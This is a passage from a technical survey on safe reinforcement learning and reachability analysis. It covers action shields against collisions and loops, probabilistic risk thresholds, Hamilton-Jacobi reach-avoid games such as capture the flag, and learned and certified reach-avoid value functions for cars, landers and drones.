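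No such bound exists when progress depends on something that will eventually happen but could take arbitrarily long. If a closed door always reopens but may stay shut for any number of steps, a robot that waits will get through, yet no deadline can be guaranteed. Chance has a similar effect. An agent that succeeds with probability one half at each attempt will almost surely succeed eventually, but it has probability 2⁻ᵏ of failing all of its first k attempts.

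### Banning loops

A shield can stop the agent from repeating itself instead of limiting the total time. In the two-state game, if the agent can't wait twice in a row, it must go by its second move. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a simulated robot that had to reach a target among obstacles using laser distance sensors and no map.

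The shield has one rule against collisions and one against loops. Positions and actions are continuous, so the robot would almost never repeat them exactly. The loop rule therefore groups similar positions and headings into cells, and does the same for actions. It keeps a list of the robot's recent pairs of position-heading cell and action cell, and blocks any action that would repeat a pair on the list. When the shield has to replace an action, an optimizer can choose the allowed action closest to the original.

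Kim and colleagues tested five agents: two fully trained, two partly trained, and one deliberately unsafe. They made the unsafe agent by removing the distance sensors from the first fully trained one. The rates below are averages over five sets of 100 runs.

| Agent | Collisions, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, collision rule | Success, loop rule added | Success, optimizer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
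| Expert A | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Expert B | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Moderate A | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Moderate B | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Unsafe | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The collision rule eliminated collisions for every agent, but most of the unsafe agent's crashes became timeouts. It still failed in 60% of its runs because it moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rule raised its success rate by 7 percentage points, and the optimizer added another 22. With these additions, about 1% of its runs ended in collisions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to gaps between the sensors. For the other four agents, the loop rule added only 2 or 3 points, about as much as the results varied between sets of runs.

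A safety shield does not always have this side effect. In a second environment, four agents had to cross to opposite sides of an open area while keeping their distance from one another. Although the agents had no training in avoiding collisions, the shield alone raised their success rates from 0.53–0.66 to 0.93–0.97.

The loop rule doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches the target. The robot can follow a loop that is longer than the list, or keep entering new cells without getting closer to the target. A rule that is too strict can also forbid every action that the collision rule allows. With a list of 100 entries and three action cells, the shield ran out of allowed actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 action cells it never ran out in the tests, but a formal realizability check proved that it could. Kim and colleagues therefore used a list of 30 entries and 13 action cells, which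 had passed the check.

### Shields that accept some risk

When chance is involved, a shield that forbids all risk may block the only way to the goal, or every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow some risk instead. For each action a, they compute val(a), the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. If opt is the smallest of these values in the current state, the shield allows a when

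δ · val(a) ≤ opt.

The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and blocks nothing at δ = 0. It always allows the safest action, so the agent always has a move. If the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ to allow more actions, then restores it once progress resumes.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses an absolute threshold δ. The shield allows an action *a* when val(*a*) ≤ δ, so a larger δ is more permissive. If no action passes, the shield allows the least risky ones.

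Both rules assess an action by assuming the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but neither enforces this. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which the probability of an accident within four steps must be at most 0.1. At each step, the agent can choose a safe action A or a risky action B, and it meets the requirement if it takes B at most once. However, the shield allows B at every step, because the agent could still choose A from then on. If each B carries an accident risk of 0.1, taking B four times leads to an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

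In general, an agent that takes an independent risk of δ at each of n steps has an accident with probability

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

For δ = 0.01, this is about 63% after 100 steps, and it approaches 100% as n grows. A small threshold at each step therefore guarantees little over a long run.

The shield could track the risks already taken, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative. It could also assume the worst about the agent's later choices, but then it may block every action. Researchers usually assess risk over a limited number of steps instead, which leaves out later dangers. Jansen and colleagues looked ten steps ahead in the arcade game Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because ten steps were too few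 to keep the ghosts from encircling the agent.

Forbidding all risk can also reduce performance. Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that the wind pushed off course with a probability of 5%, and assessed risk over 20 steps. With a risk threshold of zero, the drone flew the long way around a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it took a passage between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than with a threshold of zero or with no shield.

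TempestPy, a library by Pranger and Könighofer, connects shield computation to standard reinforcement learning software. In one of their tests, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept falls into the lava rare, while an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. The library handles only small state spaces because it lists every state individually, and users have to write the model themselves for anything other than the supplied grid worlds. The safety property in the lava test concerns only the lava. The agent heads for the goal because it receives a reward of 1 on arrival.

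## A pursuit game solved with a reach-avoid value function

Most of the games so far have finitely many states and move in separate steps, but a vehicle and its pursuer move continuously. Differential games cover such contests, with the players steering a system whose motion follows differential equations. Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of these games, and *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) also credits him with the first reach-avoid games.

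In *Automation-Assisted Capture-the-Flag*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2015) solved a two-player game of this kind, in which an attacker must reach a region of the field before a defender catches it. Earlier analyses had kept the problem tractable by restricting what the players could do. Huang and colleagues assumed only that each player has a top speed, and they let both players decide based on their current positions. They computed each player's winning region numerically, along with a strategy that wins from it.

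A state of this game is a pair of positions, one for each player, so on a flat field it has four numbers. The hazard is the set of pairs in which the defender is within catching distance of the attacker. If the field has obstacles, the hazard also includes the pairs in which the attacker is inside one. The target is the set of pairs in which the attacker is in the region and out of the defender's reach. The attacker acts as the controller, and the defender acts as the environment.

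### One number for a whole run

Two functions of the state x describe these sets. The target margin l(x) is negative inside the target, zero on its edge and positive outside. The hazard margin g(x) is positive inside the hazard and zero or negative elsewhere. Distance to the edge of the set, with the appropriate sign, works for both. If play starts at time t and ends at time T, the payoff of a run is

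J = min over τ in [t, T] of max{ l(x(τ)), max over s in [t, τ] of g(x(s)) }.

Here τ is a candidate arrival time. For each τ, the formula takes the larger of the target margin at τ and the worst hazard margin up to τ. J is the smallest of these values over all τ. The attacker wants J to be small, and the defender wants it to be large. The following table shows how to calculate J for a run sampled at four moments.

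| Time τ | l | g | Worst g so far | Larger of l and worst g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest entry in the last column is −0.5, so J = −0.5. The attacker is in the target at time 2 and has not yet touched the hazard, so it wins. If g had been 0.5 at time 1, the last column would have been 3, 1, 0.5, 1 and J would have been 0.5. The attacker would then have lost no matter how deep into the target it went later, because the worst g so far never decreases.

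J is zero or negative exactly when, for some τ, both numbers are zero or negative. That means the attacker is in the target at τ and has stayed out of the hazard until then, which is the reach-avoid requirement. If l and g are distances, the size of J also gives the margin, so J = −0.5 means that the attacker got at least 0.5 inside the target and had kept at least 0.5 away from the hazard.

A more obvious payoff is the time the attacker takes to arrive, which Zhou, Ding and colleagues, in *Efficient Algorithms for Open-Loop Reach-Avoid Games*, set to infinity if the attacker never arrives safely. This payoff jumps from a finite number to infinity at the edge of the winning region. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, note that such discontinuities cause numerical problems. The payoff J avoids these discontinuities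 because, under mild conditions, a small change in the starting state changes its value under optimal play only slightly.

### What each player knows about the other's move

The value V(x, t) is the payoff when both players play as well as possible from state x at time t. If V is zero or negative, the attacker can win no matter what the defender does.

This definition must also specify what each player knows about the other's choices. Usually, one player may use a non-anticipative strategy, which can respond to the opponent's past and present choices but not to future ones. Fisac and colleagues define two values, V⁺ when the defender has this advantage and V⁻ when the attacker does. V⁻ is never larger than V⁺, so the attacker's winning region is at least as large when the attacker has the advantage. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential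 games*, give the advantage to the controller.

The order of moves can determine whether the controller makes progress. Suppose a cart has velocity u·d, where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1 and an opponent chooses d = 1 or d = −1, as if it could reverse the motor. The target is on the left and the hazard is on the right. If the controller sees d first, it chooses u = −d and the cart travels left at full speed. If the opponent sees u first, it can send the cart right whenever u is not zero, so the controller's best choice is u = 0, which keeps the cart safe but means it never reaches the target.

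In capture the flag, the order makes no difference, so V⁺ and V⁻ are equal. Each player's choice affects only its own velocity, so one player's best direction at any instant is the same whatever the other is doing.

Both players must still know the current positions. Zhou and colleagues study a rule that is harsher for the attacker, under which it commits to its entire path in advance and the defender sees that path before choosing its own. If an obstacle has a gap on each side, the defender can go to the gap the attacker has chosen, whereas an attacker that watches the defender could use the other gap.

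### Working backwards from the end

Fisac and colleagues proved that V solves the following equation, known as a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

max{ min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V }, g − V } = 0,

with V = max{ l, g } at the final time T. Let f(x, a, b) be the velocity of the state when the attacker chooses a and the defender chooses b, and let ∇V be the gradient of V with respect to the state. The term H, called the Hamiltonian, is

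H = min over a of max over b of ∇V · f(x, a, b).

It is the rate at which motion changes V when the attacker tries to lower V and the defender tries to raise it. This version is for V⁺, and the minimum and maximum swap places for V⁻.

Ordinarily, V stays constant along the optimal trajectory, so ∂V/∂t + H = 0. The other two terms cover the exceptions. Where V = l, the attacker can do no better than count the present moment as its arrival. Where V = g, the present hazard margin determines the value, whatever the attacker could still achieve.

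The same structure appears in the algorithm. Fisac and colleagues put a grid over the state space, start from the final time and work backwards in small time steps. At each grid point and each step, they

1. update V using H, which accounts for one short move by both players,
2. replace V with l if l is smaller,
3. replace V with g if g is larger.

This matches the reach-avoid computation on a finite graph. The first update finds the states from which the attacker can force the game into the set found so far, the second adds the target, and the third removes the hazard.

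V can have kinks where it has no gradient, for example where two routes are equally good. The equation then holds in a weaker sense, and we check this by comparing V with smooth functions that touch it from above or below. A function that passes these checks is called a viscosity solution, and V is the equation's only viscosity solution.

Margellos and Lygeros had earlier found an equation for targets and hazards that do not move:

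max{ g − V, ∂V/∂t + min{ 0, H } } = 0.

They obtained it by letting the controller slow the whole system down, even to a standstill. An attacker that has reached the target can then freeze the game until T, so reaching the target at some time by T becomes equivalent to being in it at T, which is easier to compute. The term min{ 0, H } appears because the controller freezes the game whenever motion would raise V.

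Freezing doesn't work if the target moves away while the state is frozen. An existing remedy treats time as an additional state variable, which makes the grid much larger. Fisac and colleagues' equation instead compares V with l at every moment, so both l and g can change with time with almost no extra computation.

Solving for V also gives the players' strategies. In capture the flag, the attacker runs at full speed in the direction that lowers V fastest, and the defender runs in the direction that raises it fastest. Both directions come from the gradient of V at the players' current positions.

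### Safety without progress on a line

In a one-dimensional example, a cart is at position x between 0 and 3 metres, with the target at 0 and the hazard just beyond 3. Its velocity is u + d, where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1 and the disturbance chooses d between −D and D. The margins are l = x and g = x − 3.

The controller should always push left with u = −1, and the worst disturbance pushes right with d = D. The Hamiltonian is therefore

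H = (D − 1)|∂V/∂x|,

and its sign depends only on whether D is below or above 1. Write r = T − t for the time left. For D below 1, the solution is

V = max{ x − (1 − D)r, x − 3 }.

V is zero or negative when x ≤ (1 − D)r, so the controller can arrive in time if it has at least x/(1 − D) seconds. Where the first expression is larger, ∂V/∂t = 1 − D and H = D − 1, which add up to zero, so the equation holds there.

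For every D ≥ 1, the solution is V = x. It stays positive at every point outside the target, however long the game lasts.

| Largest disturbance D | Longest time to arrive from x | Can the controller avoid the hazard for ever? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x seconds | yes |
| 0.9 | 10x seconds | yes |
| 1 | no limit, may never arrive | yes |
| 1.5 | no limit, may never arrive | no, it may reach the hazard after 2(3 − x) seconds |

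At D = 1 the disturbance can exactly cancel the controller's push and hold the cart in place forever, which is safe but makes no progress. At D = 1.5 it can drive the cart into the hazard. The reach-avoid value is x in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Distinguishing them requires a second value function for safety alone, the worst g over the whole game. It equals x − 3 when D is at most 1 and x − 3 + (D − 1)r when D is larger.

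A further assumption about the disturbance, which the bound D cannot express, can restore progress at D = 1. Suppose there is always another full second ahead in which the disturbance stays at or below 0.5. Each of those seconds brings the cart at least half a metre closer, and the cart never loses ground in between, so from x = 3 it arrives by the end of the sixth. The waits between those seconds can be arbitrarily long, as with the door that always reopens, so no deadline T is long enough to guarantee arrival.

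The middle case also matters in capture the flag. In *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (Chen, Zhou and Tomlin, 2016), the defenders also succeed if they delay the attackers forever without catching them. An attacker outside its winning region may therefore be able to keep moving indefinitely without reaching the flag or being caught.

### What the winning regions look like

The winning regions of Huang and colleagues are four-dimensional sets of joint positions, which are hard to draw. A picture can fix the defender's position and mark all the places from which an attacker would win, but the marked area changes when the defender moves. *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* (2019) calls the surface between the two players' regions the barrier.

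Fisac and colleagues drew such slices for a game in which the attacker moves freely in a square and the defender moves only along a vertical line. The target moves upwards, and an obstacle grows downwards and slowly closes the gap beneath it. The attacker's top speed is 2, the defender's is 3, and the defender catches the attacker by coming within 0.1 of it.

When the defender starts near the bottom, it can block the lower gap, so the attacker's winning region covers little of the lower left of the square. The region covers much of the upper left, because the attacker can pass above the obstacle from there. When the defender starts near the top, the region reaches further into the lower left. It still covers less of the lower left than it covered of the upper left in the first case, because the lower gap is closing and the target is moving away from that gap.

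Hu, Bui and Chen (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games*, computed the regions for a square field with two obstacles. The attackers' top speed is 1, the defender's is 1.5, and the capture distance is again 0.1. With the defender at (0.3, −0.3), a lone attacker at either (−0.5, 0) or (0, 0.8) loses. This doesn't guarantee that the defender can stop both at once, since it might catch one and arrive too late for the other. Hu and colleagues solved the two-attacker game separately, with six state variables, and found that this defender can stop both.

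Huang and colleagues also had people play the game using the computed strategies. Huang (2012), in *Reachability-based control for human and autonomous agents in adversarial games*, describes these trials, which used smartphones and drones over varied terrain and unreliable radio links. When communication failed or another of the software's assumptions stopped holding, the players used the reachability information to change the plan themselves. The computed guarantee no longer applies at that point. For example, if a defender is faster than the model allows, the true barrier differs from the computed one.

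### What a grid costs

A grid with M points for each of n state variables has Mⁿ points, and the solver must store and update V at every one. The table lists the reported computational requirements for the games of Fisac and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues.

| Game | State variables | Grid points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving target, with l and g changing over time | 3 | 51³, about 133,000 | about 3 minutes |
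| The same game, with time as a state variable | 4 | 45⁴, about 4.1 million | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| One attacker, one defender | 4 | 45⁴, about 4.1 million | a few seconds |
| Two attackers, one defender | 6 | 30⁶, 729 million | about 1 hour 30 minutes |

The first two times come from a laptop in 2014, and the last two come from newer software on a faster processor. The newer setup cut the time for a four-variable problem from hours to seconds, but adding two variables raised it to hours again, even on a coarser grid. Memory use rose from 100 megabytes to 20 gigabytes. A fourth player would add another two variables. With 30 points for each, the grid would be 900 times larger and need about 18 terabytes at the same memory per point. Hu and colleagues put the practical limit at seven variables.

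To avoid the same exponential growth in memory use, *HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) replaces the grid with random sampling, using a local linear approximation of the equation. Sampling introduces its own error, which a guarantee has to account for. Grids also introduce error, but Fisac and colleagues could measure theirs on a problem with a known solution. Their computed boundary was off by about a tenth of the grid spacing on average and about half the spacing at worst.

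*Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) replaces the true motion with a linear approximation and gives the opponent an extra push as large as the approximation's greatest error. The Hopf formula solves this linear game in far more dimensions than a grid allows. A controller that wins against the stronger opponent also wins the real game, but the method may fail to find a controller even when the real game can be won. In the cart example with D = 0.9, which can be won, an error of 0.2 would raise the opponent's strength to 1.1, and the method would find no way to arrive.

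Splitting the problem into smaller games can also help. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025) separates a game between drones into a horizontal and a vertical game. For larger teams, Chen and colleagues solve the game for each pair of attacker and defender, then match defenders to attackers they can beat. Hu and colleagues extend this by assigning up to two attackers to each defender. In their simulations, two defenders stopped six attackers, compared with four under one-to-one matching, and four defenders stopped eight, compared with six. The attackers took the shortest path to the target and did not try to evade the defenders. The guarantee for the assigned attackers doesn't depend on this, but the defenders might have stopped fewer attackers in total against better opponents.

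The open-loop rule of Zhou and colleagues saves the most computation, because it only requires computing over the space of a single player's positions. They developed it partly because even the two-player game often can't be solved in real time. But an attacker who must commit to a path in advance wins from fewer positions.

### After arrival

The payoff J ignores everything that happens after the best arrival time. In the table of four moments, the attacker won although it was in the hazard at time 3. Fisac and colleagues point this out and give an alternative payoff that counts the worst g over the entire game:

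max{ min over τ in [t, T] of l(x(τ)), max over s in [t, T] of g(x(s)) }.

This rules out harm after arrival but still lets the system leave the target. Under the stricter reach-avoid-stay requirement, the system must reach the target without touching the hazard and then remain in the target.

A car drives towards a parking bay 2 metres deep with a wall at the back. Its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, so at speed v it needs v²/8 metres to stop. Entering the bay at 10 metres per second meets the reach-avoid requirement, even though the car then hits the wall. To stop within 2 metres, it must enter at 4 metres per second or less.

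The solver can account for this in two stages. It first solves a pure safety problem to find the states inside the bay from which the car can remain there safely. A car moving forward is in this set if v²/8 is no more than its distance from the wall. The solver then uses this smaller set as the target of an ordinary reach-avoid problem, so the car has to brake on the approach.

Margellos and Lygeros chain two computations in a similar way for aircraft that must pass through a given window in space during a given period. They first compute where an aircraft can be at the start of the period and still pass through the window despite the wind. That set of positions becomes the target for the earlier part of the flight. To keep the grids small, they fix the heading on each leg and solve a two-dimensional problem for each of two aircraft instead of a four-dimensional one for both.

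Some versions of capture the flag need the same treatment. In *Pursuit Strategies for Capture-the-Flag Games With Half-Plane Flag and Return Region*, the attackers must reach the flag and then a return region. An attacker can reach the flag first but then find the defender blocking its way to the return region. Solving the return leg first identifies the joint positions, with the attacker at the flag, from which the attacker can still get back. Only those positions should count as the target of the outward leg.

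## Learning a reach-avoid value function for a car, a lander and an attacker

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at about five state variables. Even a simple simulated moon lander has six: two coordinates, an angle and the speeds at which these three change. The researchers replaced the grid with reinforcement learning, which estimates the value function from sampled moves and can store the estimate in a neural network. However, standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a sum of rewards.

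### What a sum of rewards gets wrong

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.1 for touching the hazard, and each step of delay multiplies these amounts by 0.95. A short route touches the hazard at step 3 and reaches the target at step 5, so its total is 0.95⁵ − 0.1 × 0.95³, or about 0.69. A safe route takes 15 steps, so its total is 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. The best policy for this reward therefore goes through the hazard. A penalty of 1 would reverse the ranking, but the penalty needed depends on the lengths of the routes, which the designer may not know.

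Hsu and colleagues compared the two objectives on a particle that moves steadily upwards and can steer only left or right. With a penalty of 1, the sum-based learner found a decent reach-avoid set, although its paths often came close to the obstacles. When they put two thin obstacles in the way, it succeeded only from starting points near the target. Ending each training run at a collision helped for starting points at the sides, but the learned policies still hit the obstacles from the central region. The learner that used the reach-avoid payoff got nearly every starting point right, except some near the upper edge of the reach-avoid set.

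When chance affects the motion, *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that the probability of reaching the target safely equals the expected sum of a suitably designed reward. In a finite model, for example, the designer can end each run at the target or the hazard, give a reward of 1 for reaching the target, and apply no discount. Each run's total reward is then 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Discounting breaks the equality because a slow success then gets a smaller reward than a fast one.

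### Why the learner needs a discount

In discrete time and without a discount, the reach-avoid value satisfies

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u of V(s′) } },

where s′ is the state that follows s under control u. As in the pursuit game, l is the target margin, g is the hazard margin, and V is zero or negative when the controller can succeed.

This equation can have false solutions. In the six-state graph, state b has only a loop to itself. If l = 2 and g = −1 there, the equation becomes V = max{−1, min{2, V}}, and every number from −1 to 2 solves it. The true value is 2, because the robot never gets closer to the target. If a learner starts with a guess of −0.5, every update returns −0.5, and the learner wrongly classifies b as a winning state. The equation for sets had the same defect, which taking the least fixed point resolved. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid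 Value Functions* (2026) reports this defect for probabilities too, and attributes it to regions that no value from the target or the hazard reaches.

An update is a contraction if, for some γ below 1, it always reduces the largest difference between two guesses to at most γ times what it was. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. The undiscounted update is not a contraction, since at b the guesses −0.5 and 1 stay 1.5 apart for ever. Hsu and colleagues make it one with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

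V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u of V(s′) } }.

The equation describes a run that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. If the run ends, its value depends only on the current margins. At b this gives V = 2(1 − γ) + γV, so V = 2 for every γ below 1.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can now solve the equation from experience. It keeps a table of values Q(s, u) for taking control u in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each observed move from s to s′, it shifts the entry for that move part of the way towards

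(1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u′ of Q(s′, u′) } }.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the table converges to the correct values with probability one when there are finitely many states and controls. This requires the learner to keep trying every control in every state and to shrink its step size at a suitable rate.

The main theorem is about the set of states with V ≤ 0, called the discounted reach-avoid set. For every γ below 1, this set lies inside the true reach-avoid set, and it grows as γ increases. A smaller γ gives more weight to stopping now, which is never better than the best available future, so reducing γ can never lower V. As γ approaches 1, the discounted set comes arbitrarily close to the true one if the true set has an interior and V is not flat along its boundary.

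### A chain of three states

In a three-state example, s₀ leads to s₁, s₁ leads to s₂, and s₂ leads back to itself. The target margin l is 2 at s₀, 1 at s₁ and −1 at s₂, so only s₂ is a target. Since g is −1 everywhere, there is no hazard, and all three states belong to the true reach-avoid set.

The value of s₂ is −1 for any γ. Working backwards gives V(s₁) = (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ and V(s₀) = (1 − γ) × 2 + γ V(s₁).

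| Discount factor γ | V(s₀) | V(s₁) | V(s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.52 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With γ = 0.9 all three values are negative, so the discounted set is correct. With γ = 0.5 the set wrongly excludes s₀, which enters only when γ is at least about 0.78. This error is conservative. A shield based on these values might block a start from s₀, but it would never allow a start from a state where the controller cannot reach the target safely.

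The farther away the target is, the closer γ has to be to 1. If l is 2 at every state before the target, a state n steps away has the value 2 − 3γⁿ. The discounted set then includes states up to 3 steps from the target for γ = 0.9, 40 steps for γ = 0.99 and 4,054 steps for γ = 0.9999.

A large γ also slows learning, because each update then barely shrinks the error in the value estimate. Hsu and colleagues found that their neural network learned poorly if they started γ at 0.99. They started it at 0.8 for the lander and the attack-defence game and raised it in stages.

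### What the networks got wrong

The theorem about cautious errors applies to the exact solution of the discounted equation. Tabular Q-learning approaches that solution, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to, and its errors can be either cautious or overconfident. Hsu and colleagues measured these errors on three kinds of problem.

The first test used a car that drives at constant speed and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. It had to reach a small circle without leaving a larger one around it. One version of the car was agile, and the other was less agile and had a smaller target. In the second test, the lander had to reach a rectangular region without touching the ground or the edges of the screen. The third took place in a field of radius 1, where an attacking car had to reach a circle before an identical defending car came within 0.25 of the attacker.

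They compared the sign of the network's value at each state with the outcome of running the learned policy from that state. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but the policy fails. A false failure is the reverse.

| Problem | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile car | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Less agile car | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
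| Lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attack-defence game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

In every row, the rate of false successes, which are the dangerous errors, is higher than the rate of cautious errors, so the networks did not keep the one-sided error of the exact solution. The six-variable problems, which were the ones that required learning, had by far the highest false-success rates.

### Checking the policy by simulation

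Hsu and colleagues therefore check the network's value at a state, rather than trusting it, by simulating the learned policy from that state to see whether the system reaches the target safely. This check, called a rollout, can confirm a reach-avoid success in a finite run. For the two cars, it reduced the false-success rate to zero, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%.

The check gives zero false successes by design, but only if the simulator is accurate. If the real car turns more slowly than the simulated one, a run that succeeds in simulation may end outside the boundary. Hsu and colleagues expect the check to give far fewer false successes than the network alone when the simulator is slightly inaccurate, but they do not prove a bound.

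They also use rollouts as a shield for other policies. Before the car takes a proposed action, the shield simulates that action followed by the learned reach-avoid policy. If the simulated run succeeds, the car may take the action, and otherwise the learned policy takes over. This keeps the target reachable but doesn't ensure that the car ever reaches it, although they say that it maintains both safety and liveness. The agile car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.6, so it can orbit the centre for ever at that distance, outside the target circle of radius 0.5 and inside the boundary of radius 1. A shield with an accurate reach-avoid set would approve every step of this orbit, because at any moment the car could drive straight for 0.2, turn tightly again and enter the target.

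In the attack-defence game, the rollouts used a learned defender, which turned out to be a weak test of the attacker. Hsu and colleagues kept the attacker's learned policy and searched through the defender's possible plans. Each plan divided 50 time steps into ten intervals and held one of three steering actions in each, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans. Among starting states from which the attacker had won the rollout, the search found a plan that stopped it from winning in 33% of cases. In one of them, the learned defender had chased the attacker, but the better plan was to block its way to the target.

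The error came from the assumed opponent, so even a perfect simulation of the cars would not have prevented it. The true error may be larger than 33%, because a defender that changes its steering more often has more ways to win. The search contradicted only 1.2% of the rollouts in which the attacker lost, so those results are much more reliable.

### Staying in the target

A lander or an aircraft usually has to stay in the target region after reaching it. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) treats this as minimizing a cost under a safety constraint over an infinite time horizon. The usual approach gives the constraint an adjustable penalty and trains the policy and the penalty against each other, which is often unstable.

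The epigraph form avoids that contest. Let J be the cost of a policy and G its worst hazard margin. The task becomes finding the smallest number z for which some policy achieves

max{ J − z, G } ≤ 0.

For each z, the learner looks for the policy that minimizes this maximum, and an outer search adjusts z. The rewriting is exact, but whether training finds the best policy has to be tested by experiment. So and Fan report more stable training on problems ranging from toy examples to an F16 fighter jet with 17 state variables.

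### A discount that leaves the set exact

The discounted equation of 2021 recovers the full reach-avoid set only as γ approaches 1. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, removed this limitation by discounting the margins themselves. They reverse the signs, so r is positive in the target, c is positive outside the hazard, and a positive value means success. A run that arrives at step t scores

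min{ γᵗ r(x_t), min over τ ≤ t of γ^τ c(x_τ) }.

Multiplying a margin by a positive number keeps its sign, so the score is positive exactly when the arrival is safe. The states with positive value provably form the true reach-avoid set for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, even under an adversarial disturbance. The update is also a contraction, so the learner does not have to raise γ in stages.

In the chain of three states, the values are now γ², γ and 1. With γ = 0.5 they are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and s₀ is correctly in the set. State b has value 0, which is not positive, so it stays out of the set. But distant states have tiny values. With γ = 0.5, a state 30 steps from the target has a value below one billionth, and a small numerical error can change the value's sign. Li and colleagues therefore warn against setting γ near zero.

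The new value function is also smoother. Without discounting, the value changes gradually from state to state when the final time is fixed, but it can jump when time is unlimited. In one of the paper's examples, a controller pushes left against a disturbance half as strong, while the system's own dynamics drive the state away from zero. At x = 0.5 these effects balance and the state never moves, but from any point slightly to the left the controller can eventually reach the target, so the undiscounted value jumps at x = 0.5. The new value does not jump for γ below about 0.99, which makes it easier for a network to approximate.

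These theorems describe the exact value function, which training only approximates. In a drone race with 12 state variables, the trained policy reached the target safely from only 88.9% of starting states in the learned reach-avoid set, even though the disturbances were random rather than worst-case.

### Certifying a learned policy

A certificate can turn such a policy into a guarantee for part of the set. Li and colleagues simulate the learned policy from one starting state without disturbances and record its controls. They then bound how far the real system could stray if it used the same controls. Suppose that the real start lies within ε of the simulated one and that the disturbance is at most d. Suppose also that one step multiplies a difference in the state by at most L, and that the disturbance adds at most Kd. After t steps, the real state lies within

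L^t ε + (1 + L + … + L^(t−1)) K d

of the simulated one. If the simulated run is deep enough inside the target at some step, and was far enough from the hazard until then, the recorded controls succeed from every start within ε and against every disturbance up to d. Unlike the rollouts in the attack-defence game, this check covers all opponents within the bound.

A failed check is inconclusive, because the bound may be too loose. When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with t, so a long journey is hard to certify. A second method uses convex optimization to compute a tighter bound, but takes longer. Both methods can run ten times per second, so a vehicle can check its current surroundings as it moves. Certifying a whole region in advance is harder, because the number of small balls needed to fill it generally grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

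In simulation, the learned policies succeeded from every sampled state in the sets that the second method certified, both in the drone race and in a highway overtaking task with 10 variables. Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starting states, and the learned policy overtook the other drone every time, excluding a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries or position-sensor failures. The proof allows the other drone's acceleration to differ from the model by up to 0.1 metres per second squared, but it assumes that the sensors and batteries work.

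A weaker guarantee may be enough when obstacles change too quickly for repeated exact computation. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) train a network to approximate the reachability solution for a given layout of obstacles. They then use statistical tests to select the largest learned set that meets a prescribed safety level. The guarantee is probabilistic, and the method has so far been demonstrated only on a simulated robot.

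### Several goals and temporal logic

Two requirements go slightly beyond reach-avoid: reaching a target while avoiding the hazard for ever, and reaching two targets in either order. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, proved that both reduce to problems with known equations. For the first, the learner computes the value A(s) of avoiding the hazard for ever and then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with the target margin

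min{ r(s), A(s) }.

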